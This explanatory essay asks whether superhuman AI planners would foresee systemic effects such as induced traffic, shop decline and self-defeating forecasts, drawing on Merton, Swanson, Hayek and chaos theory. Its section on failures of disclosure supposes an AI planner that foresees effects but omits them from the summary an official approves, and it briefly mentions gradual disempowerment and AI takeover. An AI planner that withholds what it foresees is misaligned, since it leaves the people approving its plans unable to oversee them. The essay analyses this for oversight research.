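# Would superhuman planners foresee systemic effects that human analysts miss?

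## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that plans for someone normally needs that person's approval, and the person normally reads a summary instead of the full plan. A few lines are enough to cover a plan's direct effects. Effects that spread thinly over many people, build up over years or come from people reacting to one another are easier to leave out, and human analysts often miss them entirely. Researchers disagree about whether a planner more capable than any human would foresee them. Some expect that it would, and that the remaining problem is to make it report these effects. Others think that societies are too unpredictable for any planner, and that even a fully honest summary will leave some of them out.

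In an invented city, the average commute lasts 30 minutes. An AI planner proposes new traffic signal timings that raise road capacity by 10% and cut the average commute to 27 minutes. The head of transport reads a one-page summary that includes these two figures, a cost and a start date, but omits three other effects.

Over the next decade, new traffic fills the freed road space. Quicker journeys lead people to make trips they would otherwise have skipped, and each extra car slows the others. Duranton and Turner (2011) measured this effect for road building in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*. Using data on 228 US metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003, they found that the distance driven on interstate highways rose in proportion to the lane-kilometres of interstate. The extra driving came from residents, commercial traffic and people moving in, and little of it came from other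 roads. Because cities may build roads where traffic is growing anyway, Duranton and Turner also predicted each area's highways from old routes (expeditions of 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network). The results supported the view that the roads cause the traffic.

They express the result as an elasticity, ρ, which is roughly the percentage by which driving rises when the supply of roads rises by 1%:

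ln(distance driven) = constant + ρ × ln(lane-kilometres) + other features of the city + error

For interstates, ρ is about 1. In the invented city, this would mean that 10% more capacity eventually brings 10% more traffic, and the commute returns to 30 minutes. Earlier estimates of ρ were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, traffic would grow by about 5%, and the commute would settle near 28.5 minutes if journey time rises linearly with crowding. A planner would have to treat these values as a guide, because retiming signals differs from building lanes and because Duranton and Turner could not run their check with old routes for ordinary city streets. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021) found the same pattern in the 545 largest European cities, with a smaller effect where drivers pay to use the roads.

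The summary also omits the effect on shops. The city has three similar shopping streets, and after the change one of them declines. A few customers find another street more convenient, a shop closes, the empty window makes the street less attractive to visit, and more shops close. Which street declines may depend on something as small as whose lease runs out in a bad month.

Finally, drivers react to the forecast itself. The city publishes the planner's prediction that the ring road will be clear at a quarter past eight, and so many people read it and set off then that the road is no longer clear.

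### Planners, summaries and systemic effects

A *planner* is a person or system that proposes a course of action and models its consequences, such as a consultant with a spreadsheet or an AI system. A *plan summary* is the short account of a plan that a human reads before approving it. AI writing and programming tools already show users something similar. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in which the system lists its proposed steps for the user to check. Such a list is less than a plan summary in the sense used here, because it need not mention consequences. For example, it could include retiming 400 of a city's junctions without mentioning the effect on shopping streets.

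A *systemic effect* is a consequence that spreads over many people, accumulates over time or arises from interactions, so that nobody can see it by looking at a single case. It takes many drivers to cause the new congestion and many shoppers to close the street. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026), which presents a benchmark for policy simulators, breaks the process into steps: a policy changes incentives and constraints, people adapt, and their adaptation produces a new state of affairs. The figure of 27 minutes may be exactly right as an estimate of the direct effect in the first month, but it doesn't cover how people will adapt or what will follow. The paper traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1936 attributed unanticipated consequences to ignorance, error, immediate interest and self-defeating predictions.

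Systemic effects can extend across a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace human labour and thought. They contrast this gradual loss with the sudden takeover that writers on AI safety more often discuss. An accurate summary of any one improvement could give no hint of the overall loss of influence.

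Two kinds of question about such effects need separate names, because one can be answerable when the other is not. A *path question* asks which particular course events will take, such as which of the three streets will decline. An *average question* asks about totals, rates or distributions, such as how much traffic will grow. An average question can also be about the same shops as a path question, as in "How many of the city's shopping streets will lose a fifth of their shops within ten years?" Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable although their particular motions are not.

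Traffic flow may be chaotic in places. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) raises this possibility, while noting that city planners try to keep traffic smooth. If so, a planner might know how many jams to expect on the ring road in a year but not whether there will be one next Tuesday.

A planner that cannot answer a path question may still be able to give a warning, such as "One of these three streets will probably decline, and I cannot tell which." This is useful to an official who wants to set money aside, but much less useful to a shopkeeper deciding whether to renew a lease. So it is not always obvious whether to count an effect as foreseen, and much of the disagreement is about how specific a warning has to be.

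### Three reasons for an omission

An effect may fail to reach the approver because the planner did not model it (a *failure of foresight*), because the planner modelled it but left it out of the summary (a *failure of disclosure*), or because the planner reported it but the approver did not understand it.

Officials in the invented city could miss the new traffic in any of these ways. Perhaps the planner's model held the number of car trips fixed, so it couldn't show any new traffic. Perhaps the model ran ten years ahead and showed the roads filling up, but the city had asked about commuting times after the change and the planner answered only that. Or perhaps the summary included the line "demand response may offset part of the gain from year three", and the head of transport overlooked it.

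A failure of foresight and a failure of disclosure look the same to the person approving a plan, because in both cases the plan doesn't mention the effect. They need different remedies. Better models and data improve foresight, but they don't help if the planner doesn't report what it finds. A failure of disclosure calls for better questions, different training or some way of inspecting what the planner has worked out. It need not involve deceit. A planner that has found 70 effects and has one page to fill must drop some of them, and it may drop the wrong ones.

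Readers can misunderstand a plan even when its summary is complete. Ghosh and colleagues warn that people may accept an AI system's plan uncritically when it looks coherent. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, some of them with prompts that forced them to stop and think. Asking people to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most, and it did not add to their mental load. Participants thought a different prompt, which asked what would happen if a key step changed, was more helpful, so readers are apparently not good judges of what helps them review a plan. Participants could also inspect the finished draft soon after the plan, whereas an official who approves signal timings has to wait ten years to see the equivalent result.

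### Why the strength of the planner matters

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether failures to foresee effects are more common than failures to report them. Suppose a plan has 100 systemic effects. A human analyst foresees 30 and reports 27 of those. A stronger planner foresees 70 and reports 40.

| | Human analyst | Stronger planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects foreseen | 30 | 70 |
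| Effects reported | 27 | 40 |
| Omitted: not foreseen | 70 | 30 |
| Omitted: foreseen but not reported | 3 | 30 |
| All omissions | 73 | 60 |
| Share that are failures of disclosure | 4% | 50% |

In general, if a plan has N systemic effects and the planner foresees f and reports r, failures of disclosure make up (f − r) / (N − r) of the omissions. Full disclosure would add 3 effects to the human analyst's summary and 30 to the stronger planner's. The approver would have trouble noticing this difference, because the stronger planner's summary is still the better one, with 40 effects to the analyst's 27, and nothing in it shows how many more the planner foresaw.

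Part of the jump from 4% to 50% comes from assuming that the stronger planner reports only 57% of the effects it foresees, while the human analyst reports 90%. If the stronger planner also reported 90%, it would list 63 effects and omit 37, of which 7, or 19%, would be failures of disclosure. Better foresight therefore raises the share even when the planner is no more secretive than the human analyst. The count also treats all effects as equally important, which they are not, and it includes an effect as reported even if the approver reads it and misunderstands it.

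### The two arguments

The argument for foresight runs as follows.

1. The systemic effects that human analysts miss could be known at the time of approval.
2. A stronger planner would find them.
3. It could state them to the approver.
4. So what remains is a problem of disclosure.

Herd (2025), in *Problems with Instruction Following as an Alignment Target*, comes close to this position when discussing AI systems whose main goal is to do as their users say. Herd writes that having such a system predict the likely outcomes of a major request before acting on it would not be foolproof, but would be useful in proportion to the system's ability to predict. This is weaker than the numbered argument because Herd does not claim that the system would find everything. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about new ventures, mentions three possible reasons a machine might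 find more than a person: AI may escape human cognitive bottlenecks, take in far more information and judge more consistently.

The argument for unpredictability starts from the kind of system that a plan acts on.

1. Systemic effects depend on the path that social systems take.
2. Nobody, human or machine, can predict that path far ahead.
3. So honest summaries will still miss these effects.

According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), human society is full of feedback loops and tipping points (thresholds past which a small push produces a large change), which make the results of interventions hard to predict. Several writers add that more intelligence would help only a little. Barak and Edelman, for example, argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that large social systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon even to very capable agents.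 Even Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from AI, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagines systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, but expects them to predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's humans and computers can. Amodei's example is the motion of three bodies under gravity, however, which is a different sort of system from a city.

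*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* also collects objections that do not rely on chaos. Some situations may be so novel that nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Some of the relevant knowledge may also be tacit, like what a shopkeeper knows about a street but couldn't write down. The paper treats it as an open question whether AI can outdo people at strategic foresight.

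The approver has a job to do on either view. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even if an AI could predict every adaptive response to its own deployment, people would still need recognised procedures for challenging important decisions. The head of transport can hardly challenge a plan without knowing what the planner expects it to do.

The arguments differ on how much anyone could know on the day of approval, and the invented count shows why this matters. Suppose no planner could foresee more than 35 of the 100 effects, and the stronger planner foresees all 35 but again reports only four in every seven of those it foresees. Its summary then lists 20 effects and omits 80, including 15 that it foresaw but did not disclose. If it were perfectly honest, the summary would list 35 effects and omit 65. Without the limit, when the planner foresaw 70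 effects, the same honesty would have left 30 out. The traffic plan may also have effects of both kinds, since a good forecast could predict the growth in traffic but no one could predict what will happen to a particular street.

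## Why human analysts miss systemic effects, and which causes a stronger planner removes

The argument for foresight assumes that the effects human analysts miss could be known at the time of approval, and that a stronger planner would find them. Whether these assumptions hold depends on why analysts miss effects. A faster reader solves the problem if an analyst had no time to read a relevant report, but may change nothing if the analyst's employer wanted to hear only about commuting times.

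### Merton's five causes

Robert Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, lists five causes: ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values and self-defeating predictions.

Ignorance covers two situations. In the first, the knowledge exists or could be gathered, but the person acting cannot spare the time. Merton pointed out that people who tried to learn everything relevant before acting would have no time for anything else. A planner that reads ten thousand pages in an afternoon largely escapes this limit. In the second, the same action has different results on different occasions, because too many circumstances interact for anyone to trace them. Merton called these results chance consequences. More data and computation may make more of them predictable, but nothing in Merton's account implies that all of them would be.

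People can make errors when they judge the present situation, infer what will follow from it, or choose and carry out an action. Merton thought a common mistake was to assume that what worked before will work again. Suppose the invented city retimed the signals on one road in 2015 and saw no new traffic because a large factory on that road closed the same year. An analyst who remembers only this case will expect no new traffic next time. A planner that compares hundreds of cities is less likely to be misled by one of them. But if most of the traffic appraisals it learned from wrongly hold the number of trips fixed, it may make the same mistake.

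Merton used "immediate interest" to mean wanting the intended result so much that one doesn't consider other effects. The head of transport, for example, has promised shorter commutes before an election and asks only about commutes. Computation does not remove this cause, because it doesn't change what the official asks. It does make side effects much faster to examine, so a planner told to check for them could do so in minutes. But a planner trained only to cut next year's journey times would have no more reason to look for them than the official has.

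Basic values can also keep people from considering consequences, because people sometimes act on the belief that an action is right in itself. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, believers worked hard and lived frugally out of duty and grew rich as a result, and their wealth then eroded their frugality. A planner could trace such consequences for a council that regards free movement of cars as a matter of principle. The council might still treat them as irrelevant, and a planner that had learned the council's priorities might leave them out.

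The last cause is that a public prediction can change the predicted behaviour. Ignorance is only part of the problem, because a planner that knew everything about drivers could still change what they do by publishing a forecast.

A stronger planner has a clear advantage over human analysts when effects are missed through lack of time, and through many kinds of error. Whether it overcomes immediate interest and basic values depends more on its instructions and training than on its ability. The value of its advantage depends on how many missed effects come from lack of time and error. Medical research offers some unusually clear evidence on that.

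### A connection that nobody had made

In 1986 Don Swanson, who taught at the University of Chicago's library school, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Swanson had done no experiments. The proposal came entirely from published papers, written by two groups of researchers who had no contact with each other's work. *EpiphaNet*, which presents a search tool for biomedical researchers, sets out the steps:

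1. A search for papers on Raynaud's turns up a few reports that patients have unusually viscous blood and less flexible red cells.
2. These reports suggest looking at the literature on blood, leaving out articles whose titles mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of the remaining articles report that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. Fish oil therefore acts against the abnormalities found in Raynaud's patients, and might relieve the condition.

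*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that both literatures covered a third property, the tendency of platelets to clump, which rises in Raynaud's and falls with fish oil.

Researchers call this method literature-based discovery. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes its general form, the ABC model. If one body of literature associates *a* with *b*, another associates *b* with *c*, and no publication links *a* with *c*, a link between *a* and *c* is worth investigating. Here *a* is fish oil, *b* is the state of the blood and *c* is Raynaud's.

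People miss such links because a science with 1,000 specialised literatures has 499,500 pairs of them, and hardly any pair has a reader who follows both. The same problem affects planning. Road engineers in the invented city may know that faster traffic discourages people from crossing a street, while retail researchers know that small shops depend on customers from the other side. Unless someone reads both literatures, nobody will warn the shops that faster traffic could keep customers away. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that finding such links suits machines particularly well, because it requires more reading than any person can do.

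A controlled trial with 32 patients soon tested the proposal. Researchers at Albany Medical College reported it in 1988, and the full results appeared in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers assessing them knew which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the cold test no longer triggered attacks at the six- or 12-week visit in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

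In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented the trial as support for the method. A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), pooled randomised trials of various treatments, including three of essential fatty acids, which fish oil supplies. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so this does not prove that fish oil fails, but more than twenty years after Swanson's proposal it was still unclear whether fish oil works.

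This result gives the first premise mixed support. The two literatures contained a link that specialists had overlooked, but reading alone could not show whether it described a real and useful effect. Longer chains of reasoning are also less reliable. If each step independently has an 80% chance of holding in the case at hand, a chain of two holds 64% of the time and a chain of four only 41%. A planner could list many plausible effects on shops, buses and house prices in this way, but the city would have to approve the plan before anyone could test them.

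AI systems have begun to do the reading and some of the checking. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines programs for searching the literature and analysing data. The system, also called Robin, was applied to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, then identified a drug, ripasudil, that might do this. It also proposed experiments and used the results to revise its hypotheses. Like Swanson, Robin linked a disease to a possible treatment through an intermediate process, but it does not limit its search to unconnected literatures. Ghareeb and colleagues call the approach semi-autonomous, and the laboratory results do not yet show that the drug helps patients.

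### Does hindsight make these effects look too easy?

The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's may seem obvious only because somebody has already pointed it out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as more likely, given the events beforehand. Similarly, people who look back at a failed plan know which of many possible side effects happened, and wonder how the analyst could have missed it.

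An attempt to repeat Swanson's discovery by computer gives an idea of how large the difference can be. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's and ranked everything that might connect to it through shared intermediate terms. Ranking candidates by the number of terms they shared with Raynaud's put fish oil 1,025th, and a more refined statistical measure put it 1,512th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, ranked higher in a similar list, at 166th and 458th. An expert who spent an hour on each candidate would have needed about 26 working weeks to reach fish oil in the first ranking.

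The 1,024 candidates ranked above fish oil were not necessarily worthless, and some may have been better ideas. The paper warns against treating Swanson's answer as the correct one that a program should reproduce. It also states that Swanson did not find the fish-oil link through an open search, which starts with the disease alone and follows whatever turns up. The four steps above may therefore make the discovery look more mechanical than it was.

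A modern planner could do better than a program that counts terms. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* notes that older systems depended on fixed vocabularies, so they were confined to well-catalogued subjects and handled ordinary text poorly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends comparing claims and their evidence instead of words that occur together, and recording whether several papers rest on independent experiments or on the same data. This would help a planner discard weak candidates. In the invented city, ten consultants' reports on shop closures might all rely on one survey from 1998, and a planner that checked would count them as one piece of evidence.

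Hindsight is less of a worry when someone predicted the effect before it happened. Swanson's proposal meets this standard because it came two years before the first report of the trial. By the same standard, the new traffic in the invented city is an even better example of a knowable effect.

### An effect that analysts knew about and left out

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1962 that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to fill the available capacity. Other researchers later tried to measure the effect, and Duranton and Turner published their estimate for US interstates almost fifty years after Downs. The general pattern was therefore already known when planners designed many of the roads in Duranton and Turner's data.

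For years, official road appraisals in Britain generally assumed a fixed number of trips. In 1994, a government advisory committee concluded that new trunk roads do generate traffic. Including this effect in a forecast doesn't take great intelligence. An analyst can add an assumed elasticity of 0.5 or 1 to a spreadsheet in a few minutes, without predicting what any one driver will do, because the effect is the sum of many thousands of drivers' decisions.

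Some analysts probably thought the effect was small, or had no good local data. Immediate interest, in Merton's sense, is another explanation. An office that wants a scheme to go ahead has a reason to prefer a model with fixed trips, because it shows a larger benefit. Suppose the invented city has 100,000 commuters, each travelling twice a day. With fixed trips, saving three minutes per journey gives a headline figure of 10,000 hours a day. New traffic would eventually cancel half or all of that saving, depending on the elasticity. The new trips are worth something to the people who make them, but usually less than the headline figure.

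These omissions are hard to classify as failures of either foresight or disclosure. An analyst who has read about new traffic but uses a model without it has not modelled the effect, so the omission counts as a failure of foresight even though the analyst knew about the effect. A stronger planner would know the research too, and could make the same omission if its instructions specified the old model or if its users rewarded optimistic forecasts. The first premise holds very well for this effect, which was knowable and already known. The second also requires that the planner have some reason to use what it knows.

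### How far could simulation and pattern recognition go?

New traffic is an easy case. To foresee effects that human experts could not work out even if they tried, a planner would have to understand more than they do. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines whether AI could do this despite the limits to prediction.

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, because small measurement errors grow over time and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But these limits do not imply that humans are close to reaching them. Factors unrelated to the world's predictability, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, also constrain human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if these constraints had stopped human ability exactly where more intelligence ceases to be useful.

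Drawing on earlier research, Sotala divides human expertise into pattern recognition, as when a firefighter senses that a kitchen fire is behaving oddly, and mental simulation of what an action would lead to. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because of limits on working memory. Three factors can influence one another in six ways, counting each direction separately, while the traffic plan involves at least seven factors (journey times, car trips, bus fares, freight, house moves, parking and shop rents), which can do so in 42. A computer model can include thousands of variables, and an AI system could investigate several parts of the problem at once and combine the results.

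Sotala's evidence that better simulation would pay off comes from superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In a forecasting contest run by the Good Judgment Project, they answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union by a certain date. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened scores

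2 × (1 − *p*)²

so that a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. In the first year superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. This is the score they would have had if they had given the right answer a probability of about 65% every time, and the others 57%. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. Sotala infers that they cannot have considered vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions, and concludes that modest improvements in simulation might bring large gains.

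The inference is reasonable but limited. The contest compared very good forecasters with ordinary volunteers, so it shows that the volunteers were well below the limit of forecasting accuracy, but not how far below it the superforecasters were. And if a few well-chosen factors accounted for most of the superforecasters' success, a planner that uses thousands of variables gains only if it also chooses them well.

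Sotala also describes a professor, studied by Klein, who predicted the course of Poland's economy fairly accurately from inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange when the country decided to move from socialism to a market economy. Less skilled experts thought of only two of these factors and simulated nothing. The professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive factories more cautiously than it had said it would. Sotala argues that someone with an explicit model can add the missing factor and do better next time. But a change as rare as Poland's may not recur in a similar enough form for the correction to help.

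Pattern recognition might also help by making predictable what now seems random. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so how predictable a subject is depends partly on the tools used to study it. Sotala also cites research in which programs judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. A planner might similarly detect early signs of a shopping street's decline that no retail expert has noticed.

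But a planner can learn such patterns only if it finds out when it is wrong. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Forecasters do the same task daily and soon see the result, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out whether they were right. City planners get feedback almost as poor, because a traffic scheme's effects take a decade to appear and are mixed with the effects of other changes in the meantime.

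Sotala answers that feedback can come from records. Chess players improve by studying old games and guessing the next move, and a machine can study vastly more games than a person. Records of cities can serve the same purpose, as they did for Duranton and Turner. Sotala's case is therefore fairly strong for effects that have occurred many times in places that kept records, but weaker for an effect that would be the first of its kind. A machine cannot generate that missing experience by playing against itself, as it can in chess. Sotala acknowledges that an AI can simulate people with its existing model of human behaviour, but needs outside data to check whether the simulation was right.

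Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue, in a passage Sotala discusses, that a shock such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 may be impossible to predict, but that its consequences are much easier to foresee. Similarly, the planner in the invented city may have no idea whether the largest shop on a street will close, but it might still be able to predict how a closure would affect the neighbouring shops.

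### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A shopkeeper on one of the three streets intends to retire next spring and has told only her husband. If she does, the bakery next door will lose half its customers. Her plan isn't in any study or database, so a planner couldn't discover it however long it thought about the street.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and is held by the people on the spot. A central authority that works from statistics loses this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek was arguing for prices over central economic planning, since prices let people act on one another's knowledge without having to share it. But his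 argument also counts against the second premise, because a planner cannot always make up for a missing fact by reasoning.

AI weakens this objection but does not remove it. In reply to a related claim, that knowledge requires interaction with the world, Sotala points out that a system could study the enormous record of human behaviour in videos, forums, emails and social media without meeting anyone. Much of what was local and unrecorded in 1945 now leaves a trace. The shopkeeper's plans might show in smaller orders from her suppliers or in a search for flats by the sea, and research on Facebook "likes" suggests that machines can infer things people never stated. But the city would need access to those records, and many residents would prefer not to give it.

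Some of the facts a planner needs do not exist yet. Drivers may not know how they will respond to a faster ring road until they have used it for some months, so even a planner that could question all of them would get unreliable answers. The city could first retime 20 of its 400 junctions and observe the results, which would supply facts that no analysis could. However, a six-month trial would miss most of an effect that takes ten years to develop.

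Hayek's objection is much weaker for average questions than for path questions. Duranton and Turner did not know, or need to know, why any particular driver was on the road. The shopkeeper's retirement matters a great deal to whether her own street declines, but across hundreds of shopping streets a fairly steady share of shopkeepers retire each year, and a planner can estimate that share without knowing who they are.

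## What chaos puts out of reach and what it leaves predictable

A planner could have learned about the shopkeeper's retirement by asking her, but chaos is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, even a planner that has asked every question and measured everything as finely as physics allows can predict only a limited time ahead. This limit is much of what makes the argument for unpredictability persuasive, because it applies to every planner, however intelligent.

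### What makes a system chaotic

*The Effects of El Niño on the Global Weather and Climate* (2018) defines chaos in the standard way, as long-term behaviour that never settles into a repeating pattern, in a system that follows fixed rules and depends sensitively on its starting point. Sensitive dependence means that if the same system starts twice from almost the same state, the gap between the two runs grows exponentially, multiplying on average by the same factor in every unit of time. Mathematicians call this growth rate the Lyapunov exponent, λ. *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, calls a system chaotic when λ is greater than zero and the motion stays within a bounded region.

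The second condition matters because exponential divergence alone doesn't make a system unpredictable. If two savings accounts open with £100 and £101 at the same interest rate, the gap between them also grows exponentially, yet anyone can predict both balances. In a chaotic system, the gap grows only until it is about as large as the system's whole range, and by then one run can't be used to predict the other.

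Chaos differs from randomness because its rules contain no element of chance, so exactly the same start would always lead to exactly the same future. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, express the difference in terms of information. An observer tracking a chaotic system needs new information at a fixed rate, which is λ / ln 2 bits per unit of time for a system with one variable. For a random system that can take any value on a continuous scale, the rate rises without limit as the observer tracks it in finer detail.

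Chaos does not require complexity. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's chaotic model of 1963 has only three equations, while a city's water network has thousands of pipes and may behave very regularly. Chaos is also different from ignorance, although together they limit prediction. If an analyst doesn't know about a retirement, learning that one fact solves the problem. New facts also help in a chaotic system, but much less than one would expect.

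### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ₀. After a time t, the error has grown to roughly

error = δ₀ × e^(λt)

The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple base rate. If a user needs a more precise answer, Δ is smaller and T is shorter.

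Better measurement extends the forecast horizon only logarithmically. Making the initial error k times smaller adds ln(k)/λ to the horizon, however long it was before. If errors double every three days, which is within the range of two to four days that Lorenz gave for models of the atmosphere in *Climatic Predictability* (1975), each halving of the initial error adds three days, and measurements a thousand times better add about a month. Steady gains therefore require exponential improvement. Heninger and Johnson suspect that this is why weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

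Tolerating a larger error also extends the horizon only logarithmically. The growth rate, λ, matters far more, because halving it doubles the horizon. Thinking harder doesn't change λ, though intervening in the system sometimes does. The formula is idealised, since it assumes that errors are tiny and that one growth rate describes the whole period. Much of the review by Boffetta and colleagues deals with realistic cases in which neither is true.

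### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball machine. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at least L = 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. A small error in the player's aim grows as follows.

1. The ball hits a disk at a distance b from dead centre, where b = R sin θ and θ is the angle at which the ball meets the surface. A small error db in the aim therefore changes the angle by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
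2. The ball bounces off at the mirror-image angle, so two slightly different shots leave in directions that differ by 2dθ.
3. By the time they reach the next disk, the two shots are at least 2L × dθ apart.
4. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least 2L/R times the old one.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Starting with a smaller error is impossible even in principle. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain, and its path would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

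Under the horizon formula, even a large gain in precision extends a prediction only a little. If the tolerable error is 2 cm, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about 3.3 bounces. A machine a million times more precise gains only 8.6 bounces, for a total of just under 12, which is the limit set by physics. AI Impacts grants that below that limit, a superintelligence with better cameras and a better-made board might still outdo people at predicting the eighth bounce.

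Professional pinball players still score well because they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the part of the board where its motion is chaotic. People can therefore succeed even when they cannot predict everything that will happen. Similarly, a city might prefer a plan whose benefits do not depend on which shopping street does well.

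### A ceiling for every intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits some abilities no matter how intelligent the agent is. They define a superintelligence as something with any amount of thinking power, memory and computation that still obeys the laws of physics. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson object that this would require exact knowledge, because in a chaotic system an approximately correct starting point does not lead to an approximately correct forecast.

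Exact knowledge of a system is unavailable because instruments have limited precision, theories may fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, computers round numbers, and outside influences disturb the system. A cleverer planner could reduce the errors from all of these. It could not remove thermal and quantum effects, and chaos eventually enlarges even those to a visible size.

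The argument is sound for any system that is chaotic in this way. Its importance depends on how many important questions involve such systems, and Heninger and Johnson are fairly cautious about that. They write that there are undoubtedly many tasks in which a machine could far outdo people. They also accept that a chaotic system can have predictable statistics. For example, although nobody can predict which disk a pinball will hit on its twentieth bounce, one can estimate how long a ball usually stays between the disks by watching a thousand games.

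Heninger and Johnson name two exceptions, in which the statistics become unpredictable as well. In *non-stationary* chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. If shopping habits shifted in this way, the rate at which shops closed over the past twenty years would be a poor guide to the next ten. In a *multistable* system, the starting conditions determine which of several quite different patterns of behaviour follows. Suppose people in the invented city shop in the centre because the shops are there, but would shop just as happily at a retail park if the shops moved. The city then has two possible futures with very different numbers of shops in the centre, and a small event might determine which one occurs. Some patterns can survive even in such systems, and Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find ones that people have overlooked.

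They also acknowledge that limits are harder to prove for the messy systems people care about most. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but their firmest evidence concerns single neurons and small networks, which behave chaotically only in some conditions. Evidence at that scale doesn't establish whether cities or whole societies behave chaotically, which would have to be measured.

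### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction in 1975, and the distinction helps to sort the effects of a plan. The first kind is a prediction of how the climate will change over time, and the second is a prediction of how it would differ under other conditions. Lorenz's example of the second was the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which a scientist can study without predicting whether or when the doubling will happen.

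Later researchers use the terms a little differently. In *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021), for example, predictability of the first kind comes from knowing a system's starting state, and predictability of the second kind from knowing how the system responds to an outside influence. The later usage suits planning because a plan is an outside influence on a city.

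Climate can be predictable even when the weather is not. No one can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular July afternoon ten years from now, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt causes the seasons. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes how good forecasts change as knowledge of the starting state becomes less useful. They give the chances of broader outcomes, such as an unusually wet season, and eventually only the statistics of the climate. Parts of the system that change slowly can keep the starting state useful for longer. By 2015, ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, could predict monthly averages of the sea temperatures associated with El Niño months ahead, well after day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable.

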